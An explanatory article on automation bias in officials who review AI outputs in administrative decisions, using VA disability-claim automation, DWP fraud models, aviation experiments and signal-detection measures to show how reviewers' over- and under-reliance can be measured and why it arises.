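# Automation bias in officials who review AI outputs in administrative decisions

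## What is automation bias, and what does a reviewing official do?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying pilots. It now matters in public administration because many agencies use software to score, flag or summarise cases, then ask an official, the reviewer, to check the output before it takes effect. The output can be anything from a single number to a page of prose. The reviewer is often the last person who could notice an error before a benefit goes unpaid or an investigation begins.

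### A blood-pressure claim from start to finish

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays monthly compensation to people whose injuries or illnesses stem from military service. The amount depends on a disability rating between 0 and 100 percent, and a veteran whose high blood pressure has worsened can apply for a higher rating. Traditionally, one employee gathers the medical evidence for such a claim and another, the rating specialist, decides it. In December 2021 the Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), the arm of VA that handles claims, began a project at its Boise office that used software to gather the evidence. The VA Office of Inspector General examined 60 of these claims in *Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project* (2023), in enough detail to follow one of them through the process.

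The software searched the veteran's treatment records for blood-pressure readings and prescriptions, compiled a summary sheet and filed it in the veteran's electronic folder. The specialist who reviewed this output had to determine which reading was "predominant", meaning most common or prevailing, and then apply the legal schedule that turns readings into percentages. Specialists could use the sheet, but VBA had printed a disclaimer on it ("This summary does not check all sources of medical information") and required them to search the other records by hand, including Defense Department files in a separate viewer. They also had to judge whether the evidence was enough without a medical examination.

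The specialist then issues a rating decision, which states and explains the outcome on each issue. Federal law requires the notice to the veteran to summarise the evidence VA considered, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026). The specialist is therefore accountable for having considered that evidence. A senior colleague's sign-off does not guarantee that the decision has been checked again. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) began with a hotline allegation that an employee in Philadelphia was "blindly" approving hundreds of rating decisions a day.

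In the blood-pressure claim, the sheet listed two readings from a VA medical centre, one of them high enough for an increase. The software had missed a third reading in the treatment records, taken the same day, that was too low. The specialist appears to have used only the two readings on the sheet, and granted the increase. The evidence did not support the increase, because only one of the three readings qualified.

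The VA Office of Inspector General found duplicate, incorrect or missing evidence on 28 of the 60 sheets. One sheet listed a reading dated 1902, for a veteran born in 1959, and presented oxygen levels as blood pressure. Sixteen of the 60 decisions were wrong, but the inspectors mainly blamed unclear guidance, so the figure does not measure automation bias. The interviews are more telling, because specialists said that, despite the disclaimer, they saw a risk that they would decide claims from the sheet alone.

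That early tool was a rules-based search engine. VA's inventory describes the current one, Automated Decision Support, as machine learning. Margarita Devlin, a senior official, told Congress that employees see screens reading "this has been satisfied" for each element of a claim, and that the tool "does not make any decisions" (Government Executive, *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing*, 2026). Hogan's *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (2026) reports employees' complaints that the tool makes mistakes, which can lead to errors and to delayed or denied benefits.

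### Four kinds of output

Some kinds of output take a reviewer much more time and effort to check than others.

A risk score is a number that expresses how likely an event is, such as a new offence by a defendant. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc note in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (2022) that criminal courts use such scores. A single case cannot prove a score wrong, because a defendant with a 70 percent score who never reoffends may belong to the 30 percent who were expected not to. A score is calibrated if the stated probability matches how often the event happens across many cases, so no reviewer can establish calibration from one file. The reviewer can, however, check that the data behind the score are correct and look for relevant facts that the model did not use.

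A flag for investigation picks out a case for closer attention without proposing an outcome. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag high-risk requests for an advance on Universal Credit, a state benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, these requests go to an employee who reviews all the relevant information and approves or declines them. Control cases are mixed in, and the employee sees no risk rating and does not know that a model made the referral. The employee therefore has to investigate each case from scratch, which is laborious but leaves little model output to defer to. However, nobody reviews a fraudulent request that the model passes unless it is in the control group.

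With a recommended decision, the system proposes the answer itself. The chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, testified that VA expects generative AI to take on "preliminary adjudication" of disability claims (Thomas, 2026, *VA Disability Benefits*). The "satisfied" screens already propose answers on a small scale. One of Devlin's examples was whether a Navy veteran had served within 12 nautical miles of certain areas. To check that answer properly, a reviewer has to find the service dates and the ship's position and apply the rule again, which is close to deciding the point without help.

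Generated text is prose that a system writes about a case. VA uses AI to fill out the toxic exposure memos that some claims need, as U.S. Medicine reported. A reviewer can compare each sentence of such a memo with the file. Finding omissions takes longer because the reviewer has to read the whole file.

### What can go wrong in a review

Definitions of automation bias vary. *Summary of “AI Safety and Automation Bias”*, from CSET, a research institute at Georgetown University, defines it as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. It helps to distinguish automation bias, which is a habit of mind, from over-reliance, which is the result when someone accepts wrong outputs that a reasonable check would have caught. If the missing third reading had been high, the same shortcut would have produced a correct rating, so there would have been automation bias without over-reliance.

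An error of commission is acting on a wrong output, as when a caseworker stops a payment because a system has matched the claimant to another person's earnings. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a model that uses the wording of claimants' messages to predict which ones may indicate a risk of harm, so that staff can answer urgent messages sooner. A caseworker would make an error of omission if a claimant described a danger in words the model did not detect and the caseworker left the message in the queue because it was not flagged. The blood-pressure claim has elements of both errors, since the specialist acted on a misleading sheet and overlooked a reading that was not on it.

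Complacency is lax monitoring of a system that seems to be running well, and it can affect managers as much as reviewers. VBA's quality staff reported 100 percent accuracy for summary sheets that the VA Office of Inspector General found deficient. Project documents recorded problems with the sheets as early as January 2022, yet the project's leaders did not question the 100 percent result. A contractor later found deficiencies on every sheet it examined.

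Officials can also show under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring outputs that are right. For example, a fraud officer who has investigated many false flags may dismiss the next one even though it is correct. An override is a decision that departs from the output, so its merit depends on whether the output was right. Suppose a reviewer handles 100 outputs, 10 of them wrong, and overrides two of the wrong ones and one that was right. The agreement rate, the share of all outputs accepted, is 97 percent. The catch rate, the share of wrong outputs corrected, is 20 percent. The override of the right output is a false override. An agency that tracked only the agreement rate would not know that the reviewer had accepted eight wrong outputs.

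Alon-Barkat and Busuioc add selective adherence, which means following an output more readily when it fits a prior belief or stereotype. An investigator might immediately accept a high-risk flag on an immigrant family but look for an innocent explanation when the same flag is attached to a family like their own. The average rate of agreement with the system's outputs could still look normal.

### Origins in aviation

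By the 1990s, computers were flying airliners, navigating them and diagnosing their faults, and psychologists suspected that crews had stopped checking the instruments for themselves. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without a computer aid on the same simulated flight task. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the same experiment, judging by its design and figures.

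Eighty students each flew eight short flights on a desktop computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. There were 100 such events. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid did not announce six of the events, and for six others it recommended a response that the instruments contradicted.

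Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 percent, compared with 0.18, or 3 percent, for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives, about 65 percent, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They could easily have checked the directives, since the correct reading was on the same screen. On average, they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82 percent when it was 94 percent.

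Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. Automation bias did harm only when the aid failed, and the aid's benefit on the other events outweighed that harm. The 65 percent figure has no baseline, because students without an aid could not receive wrong directives. The participants were also novices who had practiced for ten minutes and had to attend to a joystick at the same time.

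Trained pilots did no better in a more realistic simulator. Aviation Today (2000) described flights in which the warning system reported an engine fire that other indicators did not confirm. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, though they wrote afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. Officials' own accounts of whether they checked a file may therefore be unreliable.

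Parasuraman and Riley had already proposed a wider set of terms in 1997. "Use" means that the operator voluntarily switches automation on or off. "Misuse" is over-reliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglect of automation that could help. "Abuse" means that designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the remaining tasks to people, without regard for how well people perform them. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let a faulty navigation system take it off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers.

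Disuse often follows false alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of these to designers who ignore how rare the target event is. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 benefit requests, 100 are fraudulent, and a model flags 90 of them along with 5 percent of the honest requests. That adds 495 false alarms, so only about 15 percent of all flags are correct. A reviewer who learns from experience to discount the flags is responding sensibly, but will still miss some of the 90 fraudulent requests that the model flagged.

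### How an office differs from a cockpit

A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine usually finds out soon, but a rating specialist may never hear of a mistake, especially one like the unwarranted increase, which gave the veteran no reason to appeal. VBA's regular quality checks had covered only three of the project's 183 claims and found no errors, while the VA Office of Inspector General found 16 errors in its sample of 60 claims. Without feedback, the job feels much the same to reviewers whether or not they do the check.

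The official is also physically separated from the person who bears the consequences. Pilots are in the aircraft with their passengers, whereas a claimant learns of the decision from a letter and may not know that a reading was missing.

It can also be unclear what counts as an error. In the simulator, the experimenters stipulated that the gauges were right. The blood-pressure project had no such agreed standard, because its guidance on "predominant" readings differed from VBA's manual. The overall error rate is also disputed. In the 2026 hearing that Government Executive covered, VA reported 94 percent accuracy by issue, and a congressman replied that accuracy was 83.31 percent by claim, where one wrong issue makes the whole claim count as wrong.

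The cockpit error rates therefore cannot be used as estimates for offices. An official has no aircraft to control and often has more time than a pilot, but checking a file takes far longer than glancing at a gauge.

### Why agencies adopt the tools and keep a reviewer

Backlogs are the most pressing reason. According to Thomas, a single change to the Agent Orange rules in 2010 left VA with 260,000 claims to decide. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reported that some 600,000 claims were pending in July 2026 and that 80 percent of them were stuck in evidence-gathering. The software speeds up that step. VA says its average processing time fell from 141 days in January 2025 to 81 in spring 2026, but how much of that is due to automation is uncertain. During the blood-pressure project, a senior official in VA's technology office conceded that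 faster decisions might simply reflect the priority those claims received.

Agencies also hope for lower costs and more consistent decisions. DWP once interviewed every new claimant before paying an advance. It now focuses on the requests its model flags, and says the model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random sample. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc add the "promise of neutrality", the expectation that an algorithm will be free of the prejudices of the official it assists.

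According to the same paper, agencies usually keep a person in the process as a safeguard, because full automation seems inappropriate for decisions that weigh heavily on someone's life and because algorithms can reproduce the bias in their data. In the United States, a 2022 law on veterans' benefits required VA to plan its modernisation around the principle that automation "should not be end-to-end".

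As an exception, VA software can grant death benefits to survivors with no human involvement, and it passes claims it cannot grant to staff. The VA Office of Inspector General estimated that the evidence supported most of about 8,100 such grants, but that nearly all the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural deficiency, such as an incomplete summary of the evidence.

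## How can over-reliance be told apart from reasonable trust?

Accepting nearly every output is sensible when a tool is nearly always right. An agency therefore has to know which outputs its reviewers accept to find out whether they rely on the tool too much. Agencies usually publish the agreement rate, which shows only the share of outputs that reviewers accept.

### Two offices with the same agreement rate

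Suppose a tool proposes answers to 1,000 yes-or-no claims and gets 50 of them wrong. The reviewers in office A overturn 30 outputs. Ten of these overrides correct an error, and the other 20 replace a right answer with a wrong one. The reviewers also accept the remaining 40 wrong outputs, which leaves 60 errors. The agency would have made 50 if it had sent out the tool's answers without review.

Office B also overturns 30 outputs, but 28 of those outputs were wrong and 2 were right. It misses 22 errors and adds 2, so 24 remain. Both offices agree with the tool 97 percent of the time.

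Suppose an AI tool produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers override 30. The agreement rate is 97 percent whichever outputs they override. If x of the overrides fall on wrong outputs, reviewers miss 50 − x errors and create 30 − x new ones, for a total of 80 − 2x. The total can therefore range from 20 to 80 errors, and reviewers improve on the tool only if more than half of their overrides fall on wrong outputs.

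The offices also differ in two other rates. The catch rate is 10 out of 50 wrong outputs in office A (20 percent) and 28 out of 50 in office B (56 percent). The false override rate, the share of correct outputs that reviewers overturn, is 20 out of 950 in office A (2.1 percent) and 2 out of 950 in office B (0.2 percent). An agency needs both rates, because a reviewer who overturned everything would have a perfect catch rate but get 950 claims wrong.

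*Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a paper on measuring how organisations use AI, reports that researchers commonly pair the override rate with override accuracy, the share of overrides that were justified. Override accuracy is 33 percent in office A and 93 percent in office B, so it distinguishes them. But it does not count the errors that reviewers accept. A reviewer who overturned one wrong output and accepted the other 49 would have an override accuracy of 100 percent and a catch rate of 2 percent.

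An official's agreement with a tool may also have little to do with the tool's influence. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received a computer-generated bail recommendation in a randomly chosen subset of cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5 percent of the cases where the judge saw it and 69.9 percent of the cases where the judge did not, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway. For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance only over cases in which the person and the AI would have given different answers.

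### Sensitivity and response bias

Psychologists have long used signal detection theory to study tasks such as hearing a faint tone against noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. In this model, every output arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap because some wrong outputs look fine and some right ones look odd. Sensitivity (d′, or "d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, and it measures how well the reviewer can tell right outputs from wrong ones. Response bias is the reviewer's general readiness to accept outputs, which depends on the criterion, the level of suspicion at which the reviewer overrides.

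Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the standard formulas for checking tasks. In the terms used here, they are:

- d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)
- criterion = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false override rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of one half becomes 0, and 20 percent becomes −0.84. For office A, the two z values are −0.84 and −2.03, which gives a d′ of 1.19 and a criterion of 1.44. For office B, they are 0.15 and −2.86, which gives a d′ of 3.01 and a criterion of 1.36. A positive criterion means that the reviewer leans towards accepting.

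| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 97% | 97% |
| Errors remaining | 60 | 24 |
| Catch rate | 20% | 56% |
| False override rate | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.19 | 3.01 |
| Criterion | 1.44 | 1.36 |

Reviewers in the offices are about equally ready to accept an output, but they differ in how well they can recognise wrong ones. Telling office A's reviewers to be more sceptical would therefore help very little. To catch 28 wrong outputs at their present sensitivity, they would have to overturn about 140 right ones. They need something that makes errors easier to recognise, such as better access to the records or clearer rules.

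Peh and colleagues also give a formula for the best threshold for overriding the tool, which depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. The tool in the example produces 19 right outputs for every wrong one. If a missed error and a false override do equal harm, a reviewer should override only when the signs in the file are at least 19 times as likely to accompany a wrong output as a right one. Office A's reviewers override at a ratio of about 5.5, which is too readily if the harms are equal, even though they catch only one error in five. Their criterion would be right if a missed error did about 3.4 times as much harm as a false override. If it did ten times as much, they would be accepting outputs too readily, which fits Peh and colleagues' description of over-reliance as a criterion "too lenient for the stakes".

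Some deference to the machine is part of good judgement. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) considers an alarm system and concludes that its operator should use two thresholds for accepting that something is there, a lower one after an alarm and a higher one without.

Both measures require a fair number of errors. If a reviewer sees five wrong outputs and catches all five, the catch rate is 100 percent and its z-score is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the total, which makes the catch rate 5.5 out of 6, or 92 percent.

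Experiments outside government suggest that low sensitivity to whether AI advice is right is common. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on matters ranging from skin cancer to fake headlines. When an AI contradicted people's first answer, they mostly kept that answer whether the AI was right or wrong. They rejected its advice 80 percent of the time when it was wrong and 66 percent of the time when it was right.

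Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI recommendations. The original researchers had suspected over-reliance. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. An agency that responded to such a problem by lowering trust in the tool would address only the smaller part of it.

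### When a check pays

Even a reviewer with good sensitivity has to decide whether to open the file at all. A check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error (a plain probability, unlike d′), L the loss from an uncorrected error and c the cost of the check. Take p = 2 percent, d = 0.6, L = £1,000 and c = £10. The expected saving is 0.02 × 0.6 × £1,000 = £12, so the check pays. If p falls to 1 percent, the saving falls to £6 and the check loses £4. The break-even point is an error rate of about 1.7 percent.

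The rule assumes that checking never does harm. Suppose that reviewers who check also overturn right outputs at office B's rate, and that each false override also costs £1,000. At p = 2 percent, these overrides reduce the £12 by about £2.06, so checking costs slightly more than it saves. At office A's rate, the reduction is more than £20, so the agency would do better not to check even if checking were free.

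In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, criticized researchers for often calling operators complacent because they missed failures of an automated system. They argued that an operator with several instruments to watch cannot look at all of them all the time, so even one who checks each as often as it deserves will miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have checked and then show that the operator checked less often.

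The same holds for a reviewer with 1,000 claims at p = 1 percent. Checking all of them would cost £10,000 and prevent six of the ten errors, which would save £6,000. At these prices, it is reasonable for the reviewer to skip the checks, even though their catch rate would then be zero.

The right amount of monitoring can be calculated, but it depends on the task. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigned penalties to the ways people divided their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constantly reliable automation had monitored in a way that incurred a higher penalty than necessary. The best monitoring pattern in that model did not depend on the automation's reliability, whereas in the rule above a lower p always weakens the case for a check.

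In public administration, the rule's weak point is L. When a benefit stops wrongly, the claimant loses the missing £1,000 and may also fall behind with the rent or borrow at high interest. Losing that sum would only inconvenience some households, but others could lose their home. The agency bears c, while the claimant bears most of L. If the agency counts only its own losses, such as the staff time for a later correction, it will set L far too low and conclude that hardly any check is worthwhile.

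Solving for L instead of guessing it eases the problem. With p = 1 percent, d = 0.6 and c = £10, a check is worthwhile whenever an error does more than about £1,667 of harm. Officials can often say whether stopping someone's main income is worse than that, even if they could not put a figure on the harm. The rule does not account for a duty to give every claimant a proper look regardless of the result, so it will not satisfy anyone who thinks agencies have one.

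An agency can learn p, the share of outputs that are wrong, only by checking. If reviewers stop checking because 1 percent of outputs were wrong last year, nobody will notice when a software update raises the figure to 2 percent. An agency therefore has reason to pay for some checks that don't seem worth their cost when each case is considered alone.

### Three ways to run an experiment

Researchers have used three main designs to study reliance, and they answer different questions.

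To test for automation bias, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave all participants the same advice but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Because only the label differs, a gap in acceptance shows that people treat advice differently when they believe it came from an algorithm. It does not show that they accept too much of it, since they may have good reason to think the algorithm more accurate. If there is no gap, researchers cannot tell from this comparison whether people are sensibly resisting both advisers or deferring to both without checking.

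Comparing decisions made with and without a tool's advice shows what the tool changes. The Dane County trial is an example from a working court. If the correct answers are known, the comparison also shows whether decisions improve overall, which is what an agency most needs to know when deciding whether to buy a tool. But the result is an average, so a tool that corrected 30 decisions and made 30 others wrong would appear to have no effect on accuracy.

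Researchers can measure reliance in individual decisions, rather than on average, by recording each person's judgement with and without advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed asked for a first decision before showing the AI's advice. A person who was right but switched after seeing wrong advice has clearly relied on it too much. However, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers cannot infer reliance if the first decision already matched the advice. When that decision and the advice were both wrong, an older scoring convention counts the unchanged answer as over-reliance, while a newer one leaves it out. The older convention is more useful to an agency because the reviewer's job was to catch the error.

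Asking for a first decision also changes the behaviour being studied, because it makes people weigh the evidence themselves before they see the output. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate, and reduced this problem by leaving two weeks between the rounds. The researchers counted automation bias only when wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate, and found a rate of about 7 percent. Some of those reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people seldom give exactly the same estimate twice.

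The third design gives people a mixture of right and wrong advice, so researchers can measure the catch rate and the false override rate directly. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted the errors. Workers corrected 82 percent of figures with errors such as two confused digits, about 77 percent of those from the wrong year or category, and only 31 percent of those that broke the rules for what counts as an emission. A study's catch rate therefore depends on which errors the researchers plant.

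How often reviewers accept wrong outputs may also depend on how common those outputs are. Four of the seven figures that Beck and colleagues scored were wrong, whereas office A's reviewers meet one wrong output in 20 and have far less reason to stay alert. The design also lacks a baseline. If 40 percent of people accept a wrong answer, some of them might have reached it without advice. Adding a group that gets no advice solves this. If 25 percent of that group make the same mistake, the advice accounts for the other 15 percentage points.

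The participants in these studies are rarely officials, whatever the study design. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they were lay people or online workers, who had no caseload and no responsibility for a claimant.

### When the correct answer is unknown

All of these measures except the agreement rate require knowing which outputs were wrong. The two-office example included that information, but in a real agency the decision itself may hide it. If a judge imposes cash bail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have stayed out of trouble after release without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

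Ben-Michael and colleagues show that randomly assigning cases to be decided with or without a recommendation partly solves this problem. Suppose, using invented figures, that a judge decides the cases of two random groups of 500 defendants. Without a recommendation, the judge releases 370 without bail, of whom 300 behave and 70 offend. With one, the judge releases 350 without bail, of whom 290 behave and 60 offend. Nobody knows how many of the others would have behaved if released, but because the groups are random, each should contain about the same number of people who would. Ten fewer of these people went free in the second group, so the judge must have imposed bail on about ten more of them. The second group therefore has ten fewer offences and about ten more needless bail orders, so the total number of mistakes is about the same. The method requires that the recommendation affect defendants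 only through the judge's decision. It gives the difference in errors between two ways of deciding, but not the number of errors in either, so it cannot supply a catch rate.

The correct decision on a benefit claim can usually be worked out from the file, so an agency can ask a second official to decide the claim again. That official should not see the AI output, because both officials may then accept the same error. Appeals are a poor substitute for this check, since many errors, like the unwarranted blood-pressure increase, are never appealed.

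The second official also has to check accepted outputs, because those contain the missed errors. Office A accepted 970 outputs, 40 of them wrong, so a random sample of 100 would contain about four errors. With so few errors, any estimate of the catch rate is rough. If a sample contained ten wrong outputs and reviewers had corrected two, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 51 percent. Some agencies would first have to start recording overrides. *Adoption Telemetry* notes that systems in use often do not link a person's final action to the AI's proposal.

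Two careful officials may reach different answers on the same file, for instance about whether a claimant's account is credible. To allow for this, an agency can count an output as wrong only if no reasonable official would have accepted it. The resulting count is smaller and easier to defend, but it leaves out borderline claims, where reviewers have the least basis for challenging the tool's answer.

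## Why do people accept machine outputs without checking them?

An agency that finds its reviewers catch few errors also has to learn why, because a distracted reviewer needs different help from one who thinks the software cannot be wrong. Psychologists have proposed several causes, and more than one can affect the same reviewer. Decades of experiments support some of these causes, while others rest mainly on argument.

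### Competing tasks

People with several things to do tend to neglect the one a machine seems to be handling. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention.

In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine and corrected faults. Participants had to step in when the system missed a fault. Those whose system's reliability stayed constant caught only about 33 percent of its failures. Participants whose only task was to watch the engine detected failures very well.

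Rosbach and colleagues point out that researchers have found automation bias in people with a single task as well as in people with several, perhaps because some outputs are hard to verify. Officials may therefore be prone to it even though they usually read one file at a time. A rating specialist who has to find every blood-pressure reading in two record systems has plenty to attend to even with no other task.

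### Long runs of correct outputs

The 1993 experiment also included a group whose system alternated between high and low reliability, and these participants caught 82 percent of its failures. The gap between the two groups appeared after about 20 minutes, which suggests that people stop watching a steady system closely only after using it for some time.

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7 percent of the tools. When only 1 percent did, they missed 30 percent. Later experiments by Wolfe's group found that when tools were rare, people could still distinguish images with tools from those without about as well, but they needed stronger evidence before they reported a tool.

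Part of that shift is sensible. Suppose reviewers recognise errors as well as those in office B, whose d′ was 3.01, and that a missed error and a false override do equal harm. With the best threshold for overriding an output, they would catch about 70 percent of errors if 5 percent of outputs were wrong, but only about 49 percent if 1 percent were wrong, because a lower threshold would then overturn too many correct outputs.

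When a tool becomes more accurate, its remaining errors can be harder to catch, so the agency gains less from the improvement than it expects. Suppose a tool gets 50 of 1,000 outputs wrong and reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors, leaving 20. An improved version gets only 40 wrong, but if reviewers relax and catch 40 percent of them, 24 errors remain, which is more than before. A large enough improvement avoids this problem. If the new version gets only 10 outputs wrong, at most 10 errors can remain, even if reviewers catch none.

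The errors that remain after a tool improves may also be harder to catch. Workers in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues caught 82 percent of simple slips but only 31 percent of breaches of the reporting rules. If a tool made both kinds of error equally often, reviewers like these would catch about 57 percent of them. An update that eliminated the slips would halve the number of errors and lower the catch rate to 31 percent, even though the reviewers were just as careful.

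A few correct outputs at the start do not seem enough to make people less careful. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures either all right or all wrong, and found no meaningful difference in how workers handled the next seven. They suggest that workers either already had firm beliefs about AI or judged each figure afresh. Many workers who saw three wrong figures may also not have recognised the errors, and so had no reason to lose trust. Beck and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more. Three figures are also a much shorter run than the 20 minutes in the flight simulation, let alone months of correct outputs in an office.

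### The effort of checking

Even an attentive reviewer may decide that a good tool is not worth checking. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell’Acqua, 2022) models this choice mathematically. In a simplified version, a correct decision is worth 1 to the reviewer, and checking takes effort equivalent to 0.1 and always finds the right answer. The reviewer therefore checks only when the chance of an error exceeds 10 percent. If a tool is wrong 12 percent of the time, the reviewer checks every output and corrects all the errors, but if it is wrong 8 percent of the time, the reviewer checks nothing and 8 percent of decisions are wrong.

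To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters and paid them their usual hourly rate, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter read 44 job applications and judged whether each candidate's mathematical ability was above a certain threshold. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback, and the other 32 counted. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so the correct answers were known. Some recruiters worked alone. The others received recommendations from one of three AI tools, and the instructions stated how accurate the tool was.

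| Tool | Accuracy of the tool alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker | about 75% | 75% | 30 |
| Stronger | about 85% | 74% | 19 |
| Near-perfect | over 99% | 85% | 19 |

The figures for recruiters with a tool are Dell'Acqua's estimated effects added to the average for recruiters who worked alone. Recruiters with the weaker tool spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the stronger one, who spent about as long as recruiters with no tool. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a mediocre tool makes people work harder more strongly than the claim that a good tool makes them lazy. Recruiters in all groups clicked to open parts of an application about equally often.

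The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the paper's reputation suggests. The one-point difference between recruiters with the weaker and stronger tools could easily be chance (p = 0.52). When Dell'Acqua also accounted for recruiters' confidence in each answer, those with the weaker tool did better, but the result was borderline (p = 0.05 to 0.06). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim, in a popular book, that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. In Dell'Acqua's results, the recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better, though this difference could also be chance.

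The largest loss of accuracy in the experiment came from under-reliance. Recruiters with the stronger tool would have been right about 85 percent of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. They were right only 74 percent of the time, so they must have overturned many correct recommendations.

Dell'Acqua suggested that stronger incentives might keep people attentive. Beck and colleagues offered half their workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but accuracy did not improve. The prize was small and few could win it, so a larger reward might still work.

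The researchers also tested what happens when rejecting an output takes more work. Half the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked an output as wrong, while the other half only had to mark it. Those who had to enter a figure rejected fewer outputs, so they missed more errors but also made fewer needless corrections. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66 percent, but that advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for differences between workers.

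### The pull of the first number

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure one sees. In a 1974 demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25 percent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 percent among those who saw it stop at 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question. An AI output usually contains useful information, so it is harder to say how much influence it should have.

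Rosbach and colleagues measured that influence in a pathology study. They modelled each expert's final estimate of the tumour cells in an image as a weighted combination of the expert's own first estimate and the AI's. The weights were 0.55 for the expert's estimate and 0.44 for the AI's, so the final estimates were roughly halfway between the two.

Moving halfway towards another estimate is often a good policy, since the average of two independent and equally good estimates tends to be closer to the truth than either one. With no time limit, the AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate, though less strongly, when it was worse than their own. They evidently recognised some of the bad advice but could not disregard it.

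The results change when the estimates are judged as decisions instead of percentages. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25 percent tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of that line. Experts switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times, which corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. The 7 percent rate of automation bias reported earlier is those 38 cases divided by all 560 estimates made with AI help. The rate would be higher if the denominator included only cases in which the AI was wrong and the expert had started out right.

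For half the images, the experts had only ten seconds. The AI's weight was 0.48 for these images, compared with 0.41 for images without a time limit. Wrong reversals were equally common in both conditions, at 19 out of 280 estimates, but the experts' estimates in these cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 points without it. With only 19 wrong reversals in each condition, neither their frequency nor their average error can be compared very precisely.

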